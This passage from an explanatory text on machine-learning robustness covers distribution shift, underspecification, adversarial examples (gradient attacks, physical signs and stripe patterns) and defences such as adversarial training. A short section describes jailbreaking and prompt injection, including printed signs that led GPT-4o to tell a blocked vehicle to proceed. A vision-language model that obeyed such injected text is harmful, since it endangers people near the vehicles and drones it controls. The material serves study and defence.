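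One example is a standard model of an epidemic, in which each infected person infects others at a rate β and stays infectious for D days. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so the early data determine only that difference. A growth rate of 0.2 a day fits both β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2. With the first pair of values, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak, and with the second, about 5%. Fitting the early data more carefully can't show which forecast is right.

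D'Amour and colleagues then trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of photographs, changing only the random seed. They did the same with 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier first trained on 300 million other images. The table gives the average accuracy and the standard deviation across copies, in percentage points.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
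|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 75.9 ± 0.1 | 86.2 ± 0.1 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 ± 0.3 | 72.3 ± 0.2 |
| Familiar objects in unusual settings | 25.9 ± 0.2 | 52.0 ± 0.5 |
| Heavy pixelation | 19.7 ± 2.4 | 55.5 ± 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 ± 0.8 | 46.2 ± 1.9 |

The scores of 50 copies of ResNet-50, trained with different random seeds, vary about 24 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and a copy's score on ordinary images did not reliably predict its score on pixelated ones. But all 50 copies did far worse on the pixelated images. The average fall is 56 points and the standard deviation is 2.4, so the choice of seed explains very little of the drop in this case.

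The random seed used in training can affect which shortcut a model learns more than it affects the model's test score. D'Amour and colleagues used the same procedure with different seeds to train 100 versions of BERT, a language model, to rate how similar two sentences are. On the ordinary test, each version's ratings had a correlation of between 0.87 and 0.90 with human ratings. The team then measured how strongly each version associated professions with men or women. The correlation between these associations and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so some versions relied on a gender stereotype much more heavily than others.

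Simple models have the problem too. The same team built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from a person's genes. Neighbouring genetic variants tend to occur together, so the models could use different variants from the same cluster and still score almost the same among British people. Their scores varied far more among people of other backgrounds, and the correlation between the models' ranks in the two groups was only 0.135.

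### Fixed thresholds

Many systems turn a score into a decision by comparing it with a fixed threshold. Suppose the scores follow a normal curve and the threshold is two standard deviations above the average, so that 2.3% of cases set off an alarm. If every score rises by half a standard deviation, the share grows to 6.7%, and if every score rises by a full standard deviation, it grows to 15.9%, about seven times the original share. The same rise multiplies the number of alarms by a larger factor when alarms are rarer at the start.

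This happened in hospitals at the start of the pandemic. The Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used commercial product, scores patients for their risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted its alerts between November 2019 and April 2020, using a threshold of 6 and at most one alert per patient per day. Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case, 9% of patients (953 of 10,159) set off an alert each day. The share was 11% one week after the first case, 15% after two weeks and 21% (1,363 of 6,634) after three. If the scores followed a normal curve, a rise of about half a standard deviation in the average score would produce this change.

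Part of the rise in the share of patients with alerts occurred because hospitals cancelled elective surgery, which kept many of the healthier patients away. But if the only change had been the absence of 3,525 patients without alerts, the share would have risen to 14% and the number of alerts would have stayed at 953 a day instead of rising by 43%.

Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so it is unclear whether the extra alerts were wrong. Many may have been right, because severe COVID-19 can itself cause sepsis. Shappell, Klompas and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality*, found such sepsis in 28.2% of hospital stays with a positive coronavirus test at five Massachusetts hospitals between 2020 and 2022. The University of Michigan nevertheless paused its alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19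 patient, because nurses said there were too many. Wong and colleagues also point out that hospitals had designed their response to the alerts around bacterial sepsis, so even a correct alert might have prompted unsuitable treatment.

The number of alerts can change even if every patient's scores stay the same. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) covers 31,951 hospital stays with an alert threshold of 25. In the first two hours of a stay, 13.6% of predictions reached the threshold, and afterwards between 1.7% and 2.9% did. If the later rate is 2.3% and a tenth of all predictions come from the first two hours, 3.4% of predictions lead to an alert. If more arrivals and shorter stays raise that tenth to three tenths, 5.7% do. Staff would not tolerate the increase well, since six in every seven patients who set off an alert already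 did not have sepsis.

### Confident errors

Most classifiers also give a probability for their answer, but nothing in training ensures that this probability drops when the inputs become unfamiliar. The X-ray model that combines the marker with the shadow has odds of 19 × 4, or 76 to 1, when the two agree, which is a confidence of 98.7%. When they disagree, its confidence is 82.6%. In the original hospital, its average confidence is 95%, equal to its accuracy. In the hospital where the marker means nothing, its average confidence falls only to 91%, while its accuracy falls to 50%. Where the match reverses, its average confidence is still 86%, but its accuracy is 5%.

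A model's confidence can even rise as inputs become more unusual. Suppose a simple fraud model computes the log-odds of fraud as 0.02 × amount − 4, with the amount in euros. It gives a 3-euro coffee a 2% chance of being fraudulent. If the payment processor starts sending amounts in cents, as in the earlier example, that chance rises to 88%. A 30-euro lunch arrives as 3,000, and the model is practically certain it is fraud. This can happen because the log-odds in a linear model like this one have no upper limit.

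D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease and compared how well the predicted probabilities matched the actual frequency of disease. Two copies that differed only in their random seed did almost equally well on the four camera types in the training data, but clearly differed on a fifth. At most one could have had trustworthy probabilities on the new camera, and the ordinary test gave no reason to prefer either.

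A frozen camera is a clear example of silent failure. In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) tested π0.5 and GR00T, two models that control robot arms by turning camera images and a written instruction into movements. Each simulated arm had one camera watching the scene and another on its wrist. The team disabled one camera at a time, replacing its feed with either a black image or the last image from before the fault. With both cameras working, the models completed at least 95% of one set of tasks. Across 450 attempts per condition, in three sets of tasks, a black image from the scene camera cut success to 28.9% for π0.5 and 51.6% for GR00T, and a black image from the wrist camera cut it to about 12–13% for both. Frozen images reduced success further, to 5.8–9.3% for the scene camera and 0–3.6% for the wrist camera.

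During the first second after the wrist image froze, the arm moved in almost exactly the direction it would have taken with a working camera. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for directions at right angles, was at least 0.99. Between 2.5 and 4 seconds after the freeze, it was about zero. A frozen frame is an ordinary image like those in the training data, so checking frames one at a time would not reveal the fault. But the correct movement for that image has changed, which makes this concept shift in the recorded data, as with the failed database join in the music-streaming example.

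The frozen image also led to more unsafe movement. When the wrist camera failed at the start of a task, π0.5 knocked or moved other objects in 43% of attempts with a frozen image and 5% with a black one. GR00T exceeded a joint's speed limit in 82% of attempts with a frozen image and 3% with a black one. Suh and colleagues suggest that a black image suppresses movement, which would limit collisions. But after the gripper had closed, a black wrist image led to more dropped objects than a frozen one.

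Suh and colleagues removed the objects from one of the robot's two camera images at a time. When the objects were missing from the wrist camera's image, the success rate fell below 3%, even though the scene camera still showed them. When they were missing from the scene camera's image, the success rate was between 36% and 57%. Losing one camera did so much damage because the robot, like the model that always follows the marker, depended on one source of information and could not fall back on another that was available.

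The tests on a real arm were small. π0.5 succeeded in all ten trials with working cameras, nine of ten with a black scene image, five of ten with a frozen one, and none when the wrist camera's image was black or frozen. The wrist result is clear, but the difference between the black and frozen scene images could easily be chance. In two of the nine successful trials with a black scene image, the arm also touched objects it should not have.

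### Where ordinary test accuracy is a good guide

After so many failures it is tempting to dismiss ordinary test scores, but they predict a good deal. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, made new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. But the ranking of the models hardly changed, and the new accuracy was close to a linear function of the old one:

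new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7% on CIFAR-10,

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2% on ImageNet.

The latest models lost the least accuracy on the new test, because a slope above 1 means that each point gained on the old test brought more than a point on the new one. This is evidence against the idea that the drop came from a decade of tuning models to the old test images, since the latest models had the most tuning behind them and should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues think that the new images were slightly harder, and they could recover the old ImageNet scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest of their candidate images. The ranking of the models is therefore more reliable than their scores, which changed by 11 points or more with minor details of how people selected the photographs.

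*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) tested the pattern on more than 3,000 models and a wider range of shifts. It plotted each model's ordinary accuracy against its accuracy under shift, transforming both axes with the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution (Φ⁻¹). A straight line explained 99.7% of the variation between models for a newer version of CIFAR-10 and 98.4% for satellite images from later years. Changing a model's design, amount of training data or length of training moved it along the line but rarely off it.

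They also offer a simple theory of why a line appears. Suppose the two classes form clouds of points in d dimensions, centred on μ and −μ, with standard deviation σ. A linear model divides them with a plane through the midpoint. If θ is the direction perpendicular to that plane, with length 1, the model's accuracy is Φ(θ·μ/σ). Now let a shift move the centre μ to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and change the standard deviation to γσ. The new accuracy is

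Φ((αθ·μ + βθ·Δ) / γσ).

In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one, so θ·Δ is close to zero. That leaves

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy),

which is a straight line through the origin. With α/γ = 0.7, a model with 80% accuracy drops to 72%, one with 95% to about 88%, and one with 99% to about 95%. The better model loses less.

This finding is compatible with the results on random seeds, where ordinary accuracy barely predicted accuracy on altered images, because the two studies compare different ranges of models. The models of Miller and colleagues cover a wide range of ordinary accuracies, while the 50 copies of ResNet-50 differ by about a tenth of a percentage point. A line fitted across a wide range can roughly predict the accuracy of a 76% model after a distribution shift, but it is useless for ranking 50 models that all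 score about 76%.

### Changes in what users ask a language model

Language models first train on huge amounts of varied text, so a change in users' questions might affect them less. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, tested this with WildChat, a collection of a million queries that people sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024. They took three existing language models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and further trained a separate copy of each one on each of 27 sets of prompts and answers, which produced 81 models.

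They then built 192 test settings in which the test prompts came from a later period, a different group of users or a different place than the training prompts. In each setting, they compared the model with an "oracle", the same language model further trained on prompts from the same source as the test. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged which answered better. The table gives averages over the three language models. The last column is MAUVE, which measures how similar two sets of text are. Random samples of the same prompts had a MAUVE of 0.96.

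| What differed | Lost to oracle | Beat oracle | Similarity of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 44% | 37% | 0.54 |
| User group | 87% | 2% | 0.61 |
| Place | 88% | 1% | 0.05 |

Seegmiller and Preum summarise this as a 73% average loss. This figure is the average share of head-to-head comparisons lost, not a 73% fall in accuracy, since a model can lose most comparisons by a small margin.

Performance fell fairly modestly over time. The older model's loss rate against the oracle exceeded its win rate by 7 points, and the gap widened as the training data aged. The oracle in these settings was trained on all prompts up to the test month, including those from the older model's period, so the two shared much of their training data.

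The results for user groups and places are far more lopsided. A generally better set of training data cannot explain them, because each group served as both the training source and the test source for every other group. Repetition might explain part of the gap. Seegmiller and Preum found that heavy users often reused the same template with small changes. They kept test prompts out of the oracle's training data, but near-copies could have remained, which would have given the oracle an advantage that has little to do with understanding a new group of users.

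Prompts from different user groups were also more similar to each other than prompts from different periods, yet models lost twice as often when the user group changed. The measured size of a shift is therefore a poor guide to the damage across different kinds of change. The 14-billion-parameter model lost about as often as the smaller one from the same family, so using a larger model did not help. This does not contradict the straight lines found for images, because the oracle benefits from a better underlying model as much as its opponent does. The comparison therefore cannot test whether better models give better answers to unfamiliar prompts.

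### When the line breaks

Under some shifts, even image classifiers show no linear relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data. Miller and colleagues trained models to find tumours in tissue samples from several hospitals, then tested them on samples from another hospital that stained and photographed its slides differently. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% on the new one. This spread remained after averaging over ten training runs, and artificially varying the training images only reduced it.

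How well a line fits also depends on the form of the disturbance. When the team added random noise of equal strength in every direction to CIFAR-10 images, a line explained only 44% of the variation between models. It explained 93% when the noise had the same correlations as the images. This agrees with the theory, which requires the spread of the data to grow or shrink by the same factor in all directions.

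Ordinary accuracy and accuracy under shift can also be negatively correlated. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data together with irrelevant features can cause this, and that shortcuts can too. The X-ray example is an extreme case. In the original hospital, the model that relies on the marker is 95% accurate and the other model is 80% accurate. In the new hospital, where the match reverses, the first model's accuracy falls to 5% and the other's stays at 80%, so choosing the model with the higher test score means choosing the one that is less accurate there.

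An opponent can also move a model off the line. The theory of Miller and colleagues assumes that the shift Δ is independent of the model, which makes θ·Δ close to zero, but an opponent who knows the model can choose Δ = −θ. Suppose a model has 95% accuracy in 10,000 dimensions, and α and γ stay at 1. Moving the centre of each class by two standard deviations in a random direction typically changes the accuracy by about 0.2 points. Moving it the same distance in the direction −θ cuts the accuracy to 36%.

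The damage may be specific to the model under attack. D'Amour and colleagues analysed simple neural networks with random first layers and chose a small input shift to harm one of them. The shift tripled that network's error but had very little effect on a second network with the same ordinary test error and a different random first layer.

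## How a small deliberate change to an input defeats a model

In evasion, an attacker can aim a separate change at each input. If he adds a change δ to an input x that the model gets right, his problem is to

maximise ℓ(f(x + δ), y) over all δ in S.

S is the set of changes δ that the attacker can make without defeating his purpose. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer t, such as "speed limit" for a stop sign, instead minimises ℓ(f(x + δ), t).

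For images, researchers usually choose S so that a person would not notice the change. One common limit lets no pixel value change by more than ε, and another caps the length of the whole change, √(Σδᵢ²). *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) treats such limits as stand-ins for visual similarity and notes that better ones are needed. A card thief is limited by the money he gives up when he changes a purchase. The simple fraud model with log-odds of 0.02 × amount − 4 gives a 300-euro purchase an 88% chance of being fraudulent and a 150-euro purchase a 27% chance. The thief can therefore get past the model by halving the purchase, but this also halves his gain.

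### Gradient attacks

An attacker who knows the model can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, g = ∇ₓℓ(f(x), y). It has one number per pixel, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. Training software already computes gradients with respect to the model's parameters, and the same procedure (backpropagation) also gives g. For a small change δ, the loss rises by about

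g·δ = Σ gᵢδᵢ.

If no pixel may change by more than ε, this sum is largest when every δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as gᵢ. The best change is then

δ = ε sign(g),

and the loss rises by about ε Σ|gᵢ|. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed this one-step attack and called it the fast gradient sign method.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" reports tests of this attack on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with each pixel's brightness changed by ε = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. A simple linear classifier got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong, and a neural network got 89.4% wrong with an average confidence of 97.6%. A change of 0.25 is easy to see, but people can still read the digits. In the paper's ImageNet example, changing a photograph's pixels by the smallest step an 8-bit image can record altered a network's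 answer.

The one-step attack assumes that the gradient stays the same all the way from x to x + δ. Its iterated form, projected gradient descent, takes many shorter steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α sign(∇ₓℓ(f(xₜ), y))).

If a pixel has changed by more than the limit, the operation Π moves it back to the limit. Suppose a pixel has brightness 100 on a scale from 0 to 255, the limit is 8 and each step is 2. After four upward steps the pixel reaches 108, and Π undoes any further upward step.

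Because the loss is a complicated function of the image, the attack can get stuck at a point in S where the loss is higher than at neighbouring points but not the highest possible. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues started the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different points, but with very similar losses. An attack that uses only gradients is therefore unlikely to do much better than a few runs of projected gradient descent, although there could still be a rare, much more harmful change that none of the runs came near.

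An attacker who cannot see inside a model can train a substitute, alter inputs until they fool it, and then send those inputs to the real model. This often works because trained networks have many of the same weak points, though the two networks that D'Amour and colleagues compared were an exception. A card thief usually cannot train a good substitute for a bank's model because he lacks the bank's records.

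### Why many tiny changes add up

The effect of a gradient attack is easiest to calculate for a linear model. Suppose the model adds up 10,000 inputs, each multiplied by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, and the attacker can raise or lower each input by 0.05. If each change has the same sign as its weight, each change adds 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 to the score, and the score rises by 10,000 × 0.0005 = 5.

If the attacker instead chooses each sign by tossing a coin, most of the contributions cancel. The sum of n random signs typically has a size of about √n, which is 100 here, so the score moves by about 100 × 0.0005 = 0.05. The aligned change moves the score about 100 times as far while altering each input by the same amount.

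If the score is a log-odds and starts at 2.5, the model is 92% confident in its answer. An aligned change in the opposite direction lowers the score to −2.5, which makes the model 92% confident in the wrong answer. A random change typically moves the original 92% by only about a third of a percentage point.

An aligned change moves the score by the number of inputs times the average size of a weight times the change per input. Goodfellow and colleagues conclude that models with many inputs are vulnerable because this effect grows with the number of inputs, even if the change to each input stays small. This assumes the weights stay the same size, but models with more inputs may have smaller weights. If each input changes by 0.05, a model with 10,000 inputs and weights of 0.01 has its score moved by about 0.05 by a random change and by 5 by an aligned one. With 100 inputs and weights of 0.1,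 a random change still moves the score by about 0.05, but an aligned one moves it by only 0.5. In this comparison, the ratio of the aligned effect to the random effect grows with the square root of the number of inputs.

### From errors in noise to the nearest error

Random noise is a weak attack, but the errors it causes indicate how close the nearest adversarial example is. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) uses a formula that relates the error rate to this distance. The formula applies to a correctly classified image, with independent, normally distributed noise of standard deviation s added to every pixel value. It connects s and m, the share of noisy copies that the model gets wrong, to d, the distance from the image to the boundary between right and wrong answers, which is assumed to be flat.

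Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across it. That part has standard deviation s however many pixels there are, so it exceeds d with probability Φ(−d/s), where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. Setting this probability equal to m gives

d = −s Φ⁻¹(m).

With s = 0.1 and m = 1%, the nearest error is 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23, from the original image. An image of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values, so the noise has a length of about 0.1 × √150,528 ≈ 39. Even for a model that gets 99% of these noisy images right, the nearest error is therefore nearly 170 times closer to the original than a typical noisy copy is. CIFAR-10 images have only 3,072 values, so the noise has a length of about 5.5 and the nearest error is 24 times closer.

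The formula assumes a flat boundary, noise that is independent and equally strong in every pixel, and a right answer that the noise doesn't change. Neural networks do not have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested how far off the formula is. For images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they found the noise level at which a network's error rate was 1%, and used projected gradient descent to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the prediction. The largest differences came from a network trained to resist attacks, whose nearest errors were farther away than predicted. The search can miss the closest error, so the true distances may be somewhat shorter than measured.

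For an individual image, the error rate for one wrong class can be a poor guide to the distance of errors in other classes. When noise of standard deviation 0.08 was added to a photograph of a panda, the network classified 0.1% of the noisy copies as a miniature poodle. The formula predicts an error of that kind at a distance of 0.246, and a search found one at 0.189. But a search for any wrong class found an error at 0.024, where the network classified the panda as an indri, a kind of lemur.

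If the model gets a share m of the noisy copies wrong, with m below one half, then at least half the copies lie within −s Φ⁻¹(m) of an error, whatever the shape of the boundary. Here s is the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This result follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about the normal distribution. Any boundary that isn't flat brings errors closer.

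These results help explain adversarial examples, but they also show that it is hard to eliminate them by reducing errors in noise. To put a flat boundary at distance 1 from an input with s = 0.1, the model would have to get fewer than one in 10²³ noisy copies wrong, a rate too low to confirm by testing random copies.

### Competing explanations

The noise formula predicts where adversarial examples lie but doesn't explain why training produces models that have them. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute these examples to linearity. Networks consist largely of linear operations, which make them easier to train, so tiny aligned changes add up in a network much as they do in the linear model. The one-step attack treats the loss as linear, so its success supports this view.

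*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) directly tested the linear explanation of adversarial examples. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning they divide the space of possible inputs into regions and apply a different linear function in each. If the explanation were strictly true, an image and its adversarial version would lie in the same region. In practice they lay in different regions, and the network was more non-linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions.

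This counts against the strict version of the explanation, but perhaps not a looser one. A path can cross many regions whose linear functions differ only slightly, and small changes would then still add up. Ford and colleagues' distances are also close to those of a linear model. But their evidence concerns the distance to the boundary and does not establish that the network is linear between the input and the boundary.

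Linearity also does not explain why a network gives weight to patterns that people cannot see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that it does so because those patterns predict the answer. They define a feature f as any function that turns an input into a number. With the two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

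E[y f(x)] > 0,

and it is robustly useful if this remains true when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every input:

E[min over δ in S of y f(x + δ)] > 0.

Suppose each of the 10,000 inputs in the linear model averages 0.02 in the direction of its weight for one class and 0.02 in the opposite direction for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. A single input barely helps tell the classes apart. But the total score averages 2 for one class and −2 for the other, also with a standard deviation of 1, so the model is right 97.7% of the time. An attacker who shifts every input by 0.05 toward the wrong class moves the averages to −3 and 3, and accuracy drops to 0.1%. The total score is a very useful but fragile feature. Unlike a shortcut such as the printed marker on X-rays, it would keep working in every new hospital as long as nobody attacked it.

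Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real images contain such features. They changed each training image slightly so that an ordinary network would assign it to a different class, then labelled it as that class. To a person, the resulting images looked mislabelled, such as dogs labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these images still achieved good accuracy on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. The slight changes must have contained real information about cats, since the network had no other source from which to learn about them.

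In one experiment, researchers rebuilt the training images to keep only the features used by a network that already resisted attacks. A network trained on these images in the ordinary way also had some resistance. When they rebuilt the images from an ordinary network's features instead, the newly trained network was accurate but had almost no resistance. The vulnerability therefore depends on the data as well as on how the model learns.

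The experiments establish that fragile features are one cause, but they don't rule out others. Ilyas and colleagues themselves cite adversarial examples that other researchers built without exploiting any useful feature. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the fragile features are useful in their own right, because researchers extract them from models trained on labels.

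A third explanation is that adversarial examples lie outside the natural data, where the model was not trained on the correct answers. This is difficult to test with photographs, because nobody can say exactly which images are natural. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) avoided the problem by using artificial drawings of curves, which a network had to classify by whether the curve crossed itself. A program drew each curve from a list of numbers and worked out the correct label. The researchers could therefore look for adversarial examples by changing the pixels directly, which usually gives an image the program would never draw, or by changing the numbers, which always gives another valid drawing.

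The network was trained on 66 million drawings. In the table, the attack on valid drawings uses the size of change that did the most damage, and the pixel attacks use changes of length 0.15, which are hard to see.

| Training images | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 98.75% |
| Clean | On the drawing | 94.8% |
| Clean | On the pixels | 12.86% |
| With random noise | On the pixels | 92.84% |

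Restricting the attacker to valid drawings removed more than 90% of the errors. So did adding noise to the training images, which in effect adds slightly altered images to the data. The remaining errors tended to be on curves that nearly touched or barely crossed, which people also find difficult.

The result is clear for these drawings, but Kindermans and Staats point out that noise training had worked much less well on the photographs in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Even on their own drawings, protection weakened as the images grew. When they doubled the width and height, and doubled the length of the attack so that each pixel changed as much as before, the noise-trained network's accuracy fell to 88.52%.

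The three explanations overlap. Linearity describes how small changes add up, fragile features explain why a model gives weight to them, and distance from the data explains why training doesn't correct the resulting errors. The last two conflict only if each is taken to explain every case. If adversarial changes only moved images away from the data, Ilyas and colleagues' network could not have learned to recognise cats from them. If fragile features caused all the errors, it is not obvious why so few would remain among valid drawings. The experiments used different kinds of images, so it is still unknown what share of the errors in ordinary photographs each cause accounts for.

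### Signs and stripes in the physical world

Outside the laboratory, an attacker usually can't set the value of each pixel. He can put an object in front of the camera, and it has to work from different angles and in different light. His aim is then to maximise the average loss over the conditions he expects:

maximise E[ℓ(f(v(x, δ)), y)] over all δ in S,

where v turns the scene and the object δ into a camera image, and the average is over viewpoints and lighting. The object need not be small or hard to see, provided that nobody removes it in time.

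A sign in plain language can mislead a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) studies drones and vehicles that use such models to decide what to do. The attacker knows the system's task and standing instructions and can test inputs on the model beforehand, but does not know the model's parameters and cannot touch the drone or vehicle. A program searches for the wording and appearance of a sign that most often produces the wrong decision across several views of a scene.

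They then printed the signs and tested them with a small robotic vehicle. A second one blocked its path, so the right decision was to stop. The table gives the percentage of images for which the model's output was to proceed.

| Model | No sign | Sign on the obstacle | Sign beside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3 | 87.8 | 92.5 |
| InternVL | 17.4 | 54.3 | 42.1 |

In one case, GPT-4o's explanation mentioned the obstacle and the risk of a collision, but cited the sign as a reason to think driving on was safe. The condition without an attack had no sign at all, so it doesn't show how the vehicle would have responded to an ordinary sign. A simulated drone landing partly fills this gap by comparing different signs. With GPT-4o, signs with optimised colours but poorly chosen words sent the drone to the wrong roof in 6.3% of cases. The rate was 25.5% for well-chosen words in plain black and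 white, and 72.8% for well-chosen words in optimised colours. GPT-4o has had several successors since, so the rates may be different for current models.

Attacks can overfit, as models do. When Burbano and colleagues designed a separate sign for each landing image, the attack succeeded 84% of the time on that image but only 48% of the time on new images. Signs designed for several images succeeded on about 71% of new images. An attacker who cannot predict the exact view is therefore better off with a sign designed for several images, even though a sign designed for a single image works better on that image.

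Striped patterns exploit a weakness in the way pairs of cameras measure distance. A nearby object appears in noticeably different positions in the two images, and a distant one in almost the same position. If the cameras are a distance B apart and have a focal length of F pixels, an object whose position differs by p pixels is at distance

Z = FB / p.

The software has to find the same point in both images, and stripes make this difficult because each looks like the next. Suppose the cameras are 12 cm apart and have a focal length of 1,000 pixels. A point on a surface 12 metres away then shifts by 10 pixels between the two images. If the surface has stripes that appear 5 pixels apart and the software matches each stripe with its neighbour, it measures a shift of 15 or 5 pixels and calculates a distance of 8 or 24 metres.

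The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that repeated patterns caused errors in several sensors, conventional algorithms and learned models. Sara Rampazzi's team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car, and an autonomous vehicle's perception system underestimated the distance to part of the car by enough to trigger automatic braking. The announcement gives no error rates, so it shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would work. Rampazzi also points out that an ordinary fence can cause the same error without an attacker.

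Patterns that fool software on a computer do not always work once printed. *DepthVanish* (2025) found that repeating an optimised texture without gaps worked poorly in the physical world. Leaving regular gaps between the repetitions, which produced stripes, made it much more effective, and the resulting patches fooled a commercial Intel RealSense depth camera. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) instead covered an object with a texture designed to merge it into the background for both cameras in a stereo pair. In tests of a complete driving system, the textures caused it to miss obstacles and plan faulty paths.

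A second camera does not necessarily protect a system when only one is attacked. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026), researchers put a scratched cover over one camera of a commercial two-camera device. The device reported a dense surface much closer than any real object, even though the other camera's view was clean. This attack requires access to the camera itself, unlike attacks that use a sign or a striped panel.

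### Attacks on language models

Words cannot be altered by tiny amounts as pixels can, so an attacker on a language model instead searches for a whole text that makes the model produce an output it should not. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) treats this as a robustness problem, alongside altered images and distribution shift. In jailbreaking, the user writes the prompt to obtain objectionable content. In prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material that the model reads while working for someone else, such as a web page, an email or, as with the printed signs, text captured by a camera.

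Prompt injection is difficult to prevent because instructions and other text reach the model in the same form. *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car*, an article in The Decoder, reports that OpenAI has acknowledged that prompt injection can probably never be ruled out completely. The article also reports that attackers given ten attempts succeeded at least once against Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most powerful model, in more than 30% of test cases. If each attempt were independent and equally likely to succeed, a 30% rate over ten attempts would mean about 3.5% per attempt. A low failure rate on single attempts therefore gives little protection against an attacker who can keep trying.

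### Training on attacked inputs

The most direct defence is adversarial training, in which engineers attack the model throughout its training and teach it the right answers to the altered inputs. Mądry and colleagues write the goal as

minimise over θ: E[max over δ in S of ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y)],

where θ stands for the model's parameters. The attacker's problem from the start is now inside the engineers' own. For each batch of examples, they run projected gradient descent to find harmful changes and then adjust θ to reduce the loss on the altered examples. With ten attack steps, each update needs about eleven gradient computations instead of one. Mądry and colleagues also found that resisting attacks takes a larger network than classifying ordinary images does.

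In tests on handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues found that random noise could not replace adversarial examples in training. Training on one-step adversarial examples reduced a network's error rate under that attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random changes with the same limit per pixel left the error rate at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise, because random changes almost never line up with the network's weights. The network trained on adversarial examples was still 81.4% confident, on average, in its remaining errors.

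A model that resists one-step attacks may still fail against iterated ones, so Mądry and colleagues trained their networks against iterated attacks. In 2017, their best CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 46% of attacked images when the attacker knew everything about the network, and 64% when the attacker had to use examples made for another model. Robey describes a later method that improved on the best previous CIFAR-10 results for both attacked and ordinary images. But giving robustness more weight in that method still lowered accuracy on ordinary images.

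Adversarial training protects mainly against the range of changes allowed during training. Ford and colleagues cite evidence that networks trained this way remain sensitive to slightly larger changes. An attacker can also search within the same range for new examples that fool the trained model. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, researchers retrained a depth model on images with scratches, then optimised the scratches again for the new model. Before retraining, the attack made objects seem up to 32.4% closer or 23.0% farther away at night. After retraining, the figures were 33.5% and 20.2%, so the defence made almost no difference against an attacker who adapted to it.

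Many other defences have only appeared to work. Some make the gradient vanish or become useless, so the standard attack fails to find errors that are still there. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences with this flaw, including image compression and random resizing, and none improved accuracy in random noise. They recommend testing in noise as a quick check, because a defence that moves errors farther from the original inputs should usually also make them rarer in noise. In at least one exception, an adversarially trained network for handwritten digits resisted small attacks but did no better in noise.

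### Guarantees within a fixed distance

A certified defence gives a mathematical guarantee that no change of up to a stated size can alter the answer, whether or not anyone has found an attack. In randomised smoothing, one method of this kind, engineers make many noisy copies of an input, run the model on all of them and return the commonest answer. Suppose the noise has standard deviation s and the winning answer gets a share p of the votes, with p above one half. If an attacker moves the input by a distance r, the winning share cannot fall below

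Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/s).

The answer is therefore safe as long as this stays above one half, which means that r must be less than s Φ⁻¹(p).

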